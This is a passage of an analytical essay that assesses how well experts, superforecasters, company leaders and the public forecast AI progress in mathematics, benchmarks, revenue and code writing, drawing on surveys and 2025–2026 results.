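Mathematics is a good test of whether people can forecast what AI will be able to do. AI can prove a theorem without customers, permits or new buildings, so slow adoption can't explain a wrong forecast. AI researchers, who know how the systems work, and mathematicians, who know how hard the problems are, have both made such forecasts. Most of those on record expected AI to take far longer to solve famous open problems than it did.

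### A contest on school mathematics

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest for paid forecasters. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each of four benchmarks. They forecast the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years.

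| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress was "much faster than predicted". The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence intervals.

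The 50.3 percent result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, it would not have counted against the forecasters' 2022 prediction, but it would have shown that their 2023 forecast of 21 percent was far too low.

Steinhardt had expected even less than the forecast of more than 50 percent by 2025, which seemed surprisingly high to him when he first saw it. He thought the typical machine learning researcher was more pessimistic still, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were too far beyond AI. This is some evidence for claim 1, that AI experts forecast AI worse than non-experts do, since few people knew the benchmark better than Steinhardt. But the evidence consists of one expert's surprise and his guess about his colleagues, because nobody had asked machine learning researchers to write down forecasts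 in advance.

Better forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50 percent in 2026.

### Dates for the famous problems

In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was about 2050. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model released in November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

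Respondents to the same survey expected AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals by about 2066. The question also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, which makes the forecast harder to score. By October 2026, AI was proving many important results, but mostly on problems people had posed.

The December 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median forecast was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

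An early arrival does not by itself prove the forecast was bad. But someone who gave AI an even chance of succeeding by 2054, and the same chance each year until it did, would have put the chance of success within 21 months at about 4 percent. If they had expected AI to improve over time, they would have put it lower.

Murphy and colleagues' panel, which also forecast driverless taxis, took up the question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. (LEAP is the panel's name.)

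| Deadline | Median expert | Least confident quarter of experts | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | | |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% or less | 81% or more |

These forecasts look more optimistic than the forecast of 2054, but the panel answered an easier question, which counted problems solved with help from AI. The panel also answered just after AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

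Murphy and colleagues found that every category of expert, the superforecasters and the public all gave similar forecasts. Technical knowledge made hardly any difference to what people forecast, though Claim 3 implies that it should help on a question about capability like this one.

The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a "yes" by the end of 2027 needed a solution published by the end of 2025. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the study, explains this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave a probability of 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

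His 2 percent will probably earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. The same forecast would score 0.96 if the question were whether AI would solve the problem at all by then. Even in mathematics, a careless question can mix a capability with an institution's response to it. Nobody knows how many of the panelists had read the rules, so their 2027 forecasts are weak evidence of what they expected of AI.

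### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. Three much larger announcements followed.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where the equations for its motion stop giving a sensible answer. The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof AI had found. Up to 10,000 copies of an unreleased model had worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

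On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model that solve hundreds of open problems or make significant progress on them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known results, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

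The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

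### What mathematicians expected

Several leading mathematicians had gone on record.

| Mathematician | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao, 2023 | By 2026, AI will be a "trustworthy co-author" in research if people use it properly | Largely right |
| Daniel Litt, December 2024 | Bets at even odds against a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Wrong, with six weeks to spare |
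| Martin Bridson, June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about a Millennium problem | Wrong: AI solved one 15 months later |
| Terence Tao, October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis "maybe 2050" | Wrong: Alpöge announced a proof 35 days later |

Bridson is president of the Clay Institute. Litt's bet is weak evidence of his real opinion, because anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not should be willing to bet against it at even odds.

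Tao, a Fields medalist who has used AI in his work for years, is the most interesting case because he was both right and wrong. His 2023 forecast, in an essay for Microsoft called *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations*, was bold at a time when ChatGPT still got simple arithmetic wrong. But in June 2025, a month before AI won gold at the Olympiad, he thought its problems were too hard for AI under contest conditions. He gave his estimate for the Riemann hypothesis ten days after OpenAI released the weaker version.

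Tao had a reason for his caution about the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or an undiscovered connection between two fields (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By October he thought it would also take a new kind of AI (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). He may have been right about the mathematics, but he was wrong to think that existing AI couldn't help to produce it.

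Other specialists were just as surprised. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even the weaker result proved in his lifetime. But general forecasters did no better. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still didn't expect one until 2035. The specialists' surprise is therefore not good evidence that knowing mathematics made their forecasts worse.

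### Who came closest

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best forecast of the Navier-Stokes result. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". Later press coverage identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. The end of that range was July 2026, about two months before the result.

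Hassabis is a distinguished AI researcher, but he also knew what his own team was working on. He may also have been partly lucky, since a different company solved the problem with a different system. Still, his statement was useful. Panel members with high forecasts often cited it, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland gave it more weight than anything else, and his forecast of 40 percent for 2030 was twice the median.

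In Todd's view, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt trained as a computer scientist but is not an AI researcher, while Marcus has studied neural networks for decades, so greater knowledge of the subject doesn't explain why Schmidt was right. He may have listened more to the people running the AI laboratories, or been more inclined to believe in fast progress.

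Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected faster progress on benchmarks than most of the panel did, but he was still too cautious. He gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. If the September proof counts as a solution, his squared error is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. Extrapolating from earlier scores helped him forecast benchmarks, but he had no such scores for an unsolved problem.

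Inside information helps mainly with short-range forecasts. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a follow-up to Steinhardt's contest, a participant said he had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's result for months. People at Anthropic had a similar advantage in November, since Alpöge told the company's chief executive about his proof several days before the public heard.

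Even the people who build an AI system can be surprised by what it can do. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September, after rumours that somebody else had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The OpenAI researchers were among the most skilled in the field, had access to the model, and were forecasting a result only days away.

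Some successful forecasts look like luck. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found a post from July 2026 that dated the proof to 21 November, the day it was officially certified. But the post was a comic story in which AI also overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. Matt Schwartz, who won $200 from the bet with Litt, has a better claim to foresight because he bet two years in advance, though one bet can't show whether he is a good forecaster.

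### Why the forecasts were so late

Many people thought insight was separate from problem solving, so AI might answer any question whose answer somebody already knew but get stuck on questions that needed a new idea. Todd says this was one reason his forecast was so low. Panel members with low forecasts made the same argument, pointing out that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

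The distinction was reasonable in 2025, but the October results weakened it. Keating says the proof of the weaker Riemann result uses many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. If much of insight consists of combining known ideas in ways nobody has had the patience or memory to try, a system that gets better at long, difficult problems will also have more insights. The November proof may have needed more than combining known ideas. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then found steps that left him "in awe".

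A more mechanical mistake was to extrapolate rising test scores in a straight line. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose a system scores 2 percent one year and 4 percent the next. The odds of a correct answer have roughly doubled, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. If they keep growing at that rate, the score after five more years will be about 60 percent, whereas adding two points a year gives only 14 percent. The score would then follow the same S-shaped curve that economists use for the spread of a technology, which rises slowly at first.

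That mistake doesn't explain the error in Steinhardt's contest. His forecasters predicted MATH scores of 12.7, 21, 31 and 52 percent, which form a steep curve, not a straight line. They were wrong because the score rose as much in one year as they had expected in four. Google's record-setting model, Minerva, had trained on a large amount of scientific text and wrote out its reasoning step by step, and no earlier score came from a model that did both.

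The history of the problems may also have misled people. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate had continued from September 2025, the chance of another solution would have been about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The panel's medians were 10, 20 and 60 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since people gave many different reasons, but for the nearer dates the typical forecast was about what the old rate would give without any effect from AI. Extrapolating from that rate applies the outside view to the wrong cases, because it reflects how fast human mathematicians worked.

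AI can also attempt far more problems than any mathematician. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on perhaps one in ten of the problems it received in October, so a prediction that it would solve any particular one would usually be wrong. But if an AI system has only a 1 percent chance of solving each of 200 famous problems, and the chances are independent, the probability that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A forecaster who thinks about a single very hard problem will find it hard to believe that AI will soon solve at least one of many.

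Forecasters have since become much less cautious. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders in real-money prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the traders had overreacted, because 5 percent had been too low and AI's earlier successes had already given plenty of warning.

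## Panels scored in 2025 and 2026: benchmarks, use and revenue

Everyone on a panel answers the same questions at about the same time, which avoids the problem that well-known mathematicians and executives choose what to forecast and when. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members also forecast driverless taxis and solutions to the Millennium problems, has been surveying hundreds of people since June 2025. The outcomes of some of its questions are now known, and so far most panelists have underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks.

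### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult.

| Group | Number | Where the institute looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors of various ages, and authors of top-rated conference papers |
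| Industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, especially those who study AI and technology |
| Policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy |

The median computer scientist among these 339 experts has 7,100 citations, and ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI. Twenty of the industry staff work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

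The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and gives prizes for accuracy. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters and 29 for the public. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the people the institute set out to represent but only 8 percent of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28 percent instead of 14. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both, which barely changed the results. But weighting can't correct the results if the laboratory staff who declined had different views from those who took part.

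Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts and found no systematic differences between the professions. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are fairly small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. With 76 people in each of two groups, a test would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

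This is the closest available test of whether technical skill matters, because the economists and policy specialists are also able and well informed but mostly don't do AI research. The groups made similar forecasts and so would get similar scores, which suggests that working in AI research makes little difference to the accuracy of a typical forecast on the panel's questions. Forecasts varied far more within each profession than between professions.

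The comparison provides little evidence for or against claim 2, that the most skilled AI researchers forecast worst, because it compares people across professions rather than within one. The institute plans to study accuracy as more questions resolve.

### Mathematics, programming and long tasks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that a doctoral student might need several days to solve. In a contest at MIT, eight teams of outstanding undergraduates and specialists spent four and a half hours on 23 of the problems, with internet access. The average team solved 19 percent.

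In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the panel expected AI's best score to reach 75 percent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd. It passed the experts' median forecast more than four years early. Only 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public had expected a score of at least 90 percent by the end of 2030.

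The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the results of a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The panel forecast the best score on the hardest level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed.

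Todd gives 53 percent by the end of 2025. This is compatible with the institute's figure of 33 percent, which it described as the lowest score at which the question could resolve. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 percent, and eight would be 53 percent. Todd was probably using a better result that came out later.

With only 15 problems, each correct answer adds almost seven percentage points. The reader also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore improved on them by less than the rise from 7 to 33 percent suggests. The experts' forecast of 14 percent, or about two problems, was still much too low, since GPT-5.2 solved five.

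METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need rather than how long the AI takes. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about 80 percent of tasks that would take an expert two hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the panel expected in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours.

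| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the other two.

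The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile because together they imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December requires growth of about 3.2 times a year, but reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 would then take only about 24 percent a year. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to about 50 percent a year. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and many panelists probably allowed for some chance that progress would stall. But METR's earlier results implied that the horizon was growing at least fourfold each year. At that rate, it would go from about three hours in May 2026 to eight hours in January 2027.

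### Superforecasters change their minds

In 2022, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI benchmark results that actually happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute found. By spring 2026 they expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. They also expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050, if it arrives this century. (The question defined this as AI that beats most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, and asked when most of the panel would agree that it exists.)

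The panel also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. Credit cards are at level 7 as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters raised their average forecast the most but still expected slightly less impact than the experts.

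Sarma and colleagues think repeated surveys like these may help identify which experts revise their forecasts appropriately when new evidence appears. The superforecasters had more reason to revise because their initial forecasts of AI benchmarks were less accurate. Forecasters who respond quickly to evidence can overtake specialists who began with better forecasts, which may have happened here.

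Good Judgment, the company that supplies the panel's superforecasters, disputes that they have become enthusiastic about AI. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

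### A survey of junior AI professionals

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Seventy-three percent of participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The participants were therefore much less eminent than the LEAP experts and expected much faster progress.

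| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
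| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These were good forecasts for a year in which scores rose so much. They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract scrutiny.

The survey's timing made the FrontierMath forecast more accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later participants gave much higher forecasts, which brought the overall median close to the result.

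Even so, the junior forecasters seem to have done better on FrontierMath than the LEAP panel, which answered at least six months later. Todd's forecast for the panel was 32 percent, which he says was higher than most. (He gives the date as the end of 2026, although the panel was asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030.) Most panelists therefore expected less than 32 percent at the end of 2025, when the score was 40 percent.

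The junior forecasters' accuracy may not support claim 2. A survey that recruits through an AI newsletter attracts people who expect rapid progress, which may explain the accuracy better than inexperience does.

Within the survey itself, however, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

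The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts of an increase were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Many participants had doubted that AI could invent a new weapon, but OpenAI's criteria also covered giving substantial help to people with only basic training.

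### Do technologists overestimate social effects?

The AI Digest survey had two questions about how much AI matters to people outside the field, and the forecasts were too high on one and too low on the other. Economists often accuse technologists of exaggerating how much their technology matters to everyone else, but only one of the two errors fits that accusation.

| Question | Value shown in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
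|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advance the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales. The forecasters expected it to grow about 3.4-fold, but their starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

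The LEAP panel also forecast too low a year later. Its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

Revenue is a better sign of adoption than a benchmark score, because customers have decided the product is worth paying for. But it doesn't show how widely the benefits have spread. A few industries that use AI heavily, such as software, could account for much of the revenue while hospitals and schools change little.

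The panel also forecast the share of American working hours spent using generative AI. Most panelists expected about 4 percent by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it was 5.7 percent. Panelists may have underestimated again partly because the survey gave them too low a starting figure. It told them that the share was 2 percent in November 2024, but the researchers who made that estimate later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1.

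If the 5.7 percent comes from a comparable measure, use grew by about 40 percent in a year, while the panelists had expected it to double. They would then have underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth. Comparing only the forecast of 4 percent with the result of 5.7 percent could therefore wrongly suggest that they had expected AI to spread too slowly.

The median expert expects 18 percent of working hours to involve generative AI in 2030, compared with 10 percent for the median member of the public. To rise from 5.7 percent to 18 percent, the share would have to grow about 26 percent a year. If it kept growing at 40 percent a year, it would reach about 30 percent by 2030.

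Most forecasters also expected no large effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026. Todd, who expected the same, says there has been no such effect. So people who follow AI closely do not always expect it to transform the economy right away.

The accusation was more accurate a few years ago. Prieto examined forecasts from the Metaculus tournament in 2023 and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. By 2025, companies were selling products that many businesses wanted, and forecasts that extrapolated earlier revenue growth were too low.

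Political and cultural forecasts still do badly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives examples from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and enough revenue by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. But he also expected a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological versions, and neither happened as he described.

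Nardo argues that AI forecasters do well when they can extend a steady trend, which works for capabilities but not for politics. Revenue also has a trend to extend, though the 2025 forecasters extended it too cautiously. Public concern hardly had one. This suggests modifying claim 3 so that the important distinction is between outcomes that have a measured trend and those that don't. Epoch AI similarly suggests that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

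### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. Many readers thought its timeline was far too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

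Overall, they estimated progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75 percent. An event that the scenario places a year after publication would come about six months late at 65 percent and about four months late at 75 percent.

The results varied a lot between measures:

- **Software:** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5 percent.
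- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a value that the scenario's leading company had reached in June.
- **Long tasks:** METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast the authors had meant to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they did publish, because their graph contained an error.

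The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged within categories first so that a category with many predictions would not dominate. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75 percent for the data they had in February, and the median is 84 percent. They explain why they prefer the lower figure, which is less flattering to them.

A scenario should also be judged differently from a median forecast. This one was meant to describe the most likely course of events, and it was expected that progress could easily take longer, so delays of a few months count little against it. The LEAP experts, by contrast, gave a date for 75 percent on FrontierMath that was more than four years too late.

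The most disputed part of the scenario is still to come. If progress continues at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo think it will take somewhat longer because they expect the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly. Some political details have already proved wrong. In the scenario, China brings its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but as Nardo points out, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

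### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd ranked several groups by how well they had forecast the previous 18 months of AI progress. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He advises assuming that whatever the leaders promise within six months will take six to 18 months.

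Todd is a member of the LEAP panel, so he was scoring himself as well as the others, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He reports that three of his panel forecasts were within his stated range and the other two were much too low. He forecast that the 80 percent time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, well above the typical expert's forecast of 3.4, and in October he thought six hours was on track. He isn't an AI researcher, so technical skill in the sense used here can't explain his success on that forecast.

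The published forecasts clearly support ranking experts above the public. The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual result on FrontierMath and higher on METR's measure. The evidence for ranking superforecasters below experts is weaker. That ranking fits the 2022 tournament, but on METR's measure the two groups gave almost the same forecast for 2026, and the superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks sooner.

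His favourable view of company leaders depends on which of their statements one counts. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but in November 2025 the best general-purpose model still correctly diagnosed far fewer difficult scans than radiologists did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, a forecast nobody can score until 2030. When something promised in six months takes 18, the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, which is how far off Hinton said he had been on radiology.

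The LEAP experts were much more cautious than the company leaders, but one widely quoted number makes the difference seem more precisely known than it is. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. An expert could answer 23 percent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it, so the answer is not a direct estimate of the scenario's probability.

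The main problem with Todd's ranking is that it may mostly reflect who was more optimistic, as may the experts' lead on AI in the 2022 tournament. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, and his forecasts would have looked much better if progress had slowed.

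The optimists could still prove less accurate on the panel's question about driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. The experts' median forecast was 20 percent, the public's was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. If the share is below 14 percent, the superforecasters will have been closer than the experts.

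## AI and programming: company leaders' forecasts and a measured trial

AI researchers write code themselves, so they should be better at forecasting AI's practical effects on programming than on other jobs. The best-known forecast of how much code AI would write came true about a year late at the company whose leader made it, and it still hasn't come true for programmers in general. In early 2025, METR measured whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Machine learning experts, economists and the programmers themselves had all expected that it would, but AI slowed the programmers down.

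### Amodei's forecast

On 10 March 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about jobs (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of ...". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

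The 90 percent was therefore due by 10 September 2025. Amodei gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that before February 2025, the company's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code its engineers merged into the shared codebase. That month, Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that can write and edit files on its own.

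By the deadline the share had risen greatly, but not to 90 percent. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. Including single-use scripts would bring the company's figure closer to 90 percent. Greenblatt relied on public statements and private conversations with staff, so these are informed guesses. He also suggested reading Amodei's forecast as roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which would give it a Brier score of 0.42.

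Claude's share of merged code passed 80 percent in May 2026, according to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions in September 2026. The filing doesn't define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If they roughly do, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic between 14 and 18 months after he made it.

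Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" the code is harder to prove wrong, because he said only that this "may" happen. Some individuals reached that point in time. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. But Anthropic as a whole had not reached that point by March 2026.

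### Whose code counts

Among the other leading developers, Google's use of AI to write code is the best documented. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Some companies outside the leading laboratories have reached higher shares. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* reports that the Russian internet company Yandex created 90 percent of its new lines of code with AI's help in November 2026.

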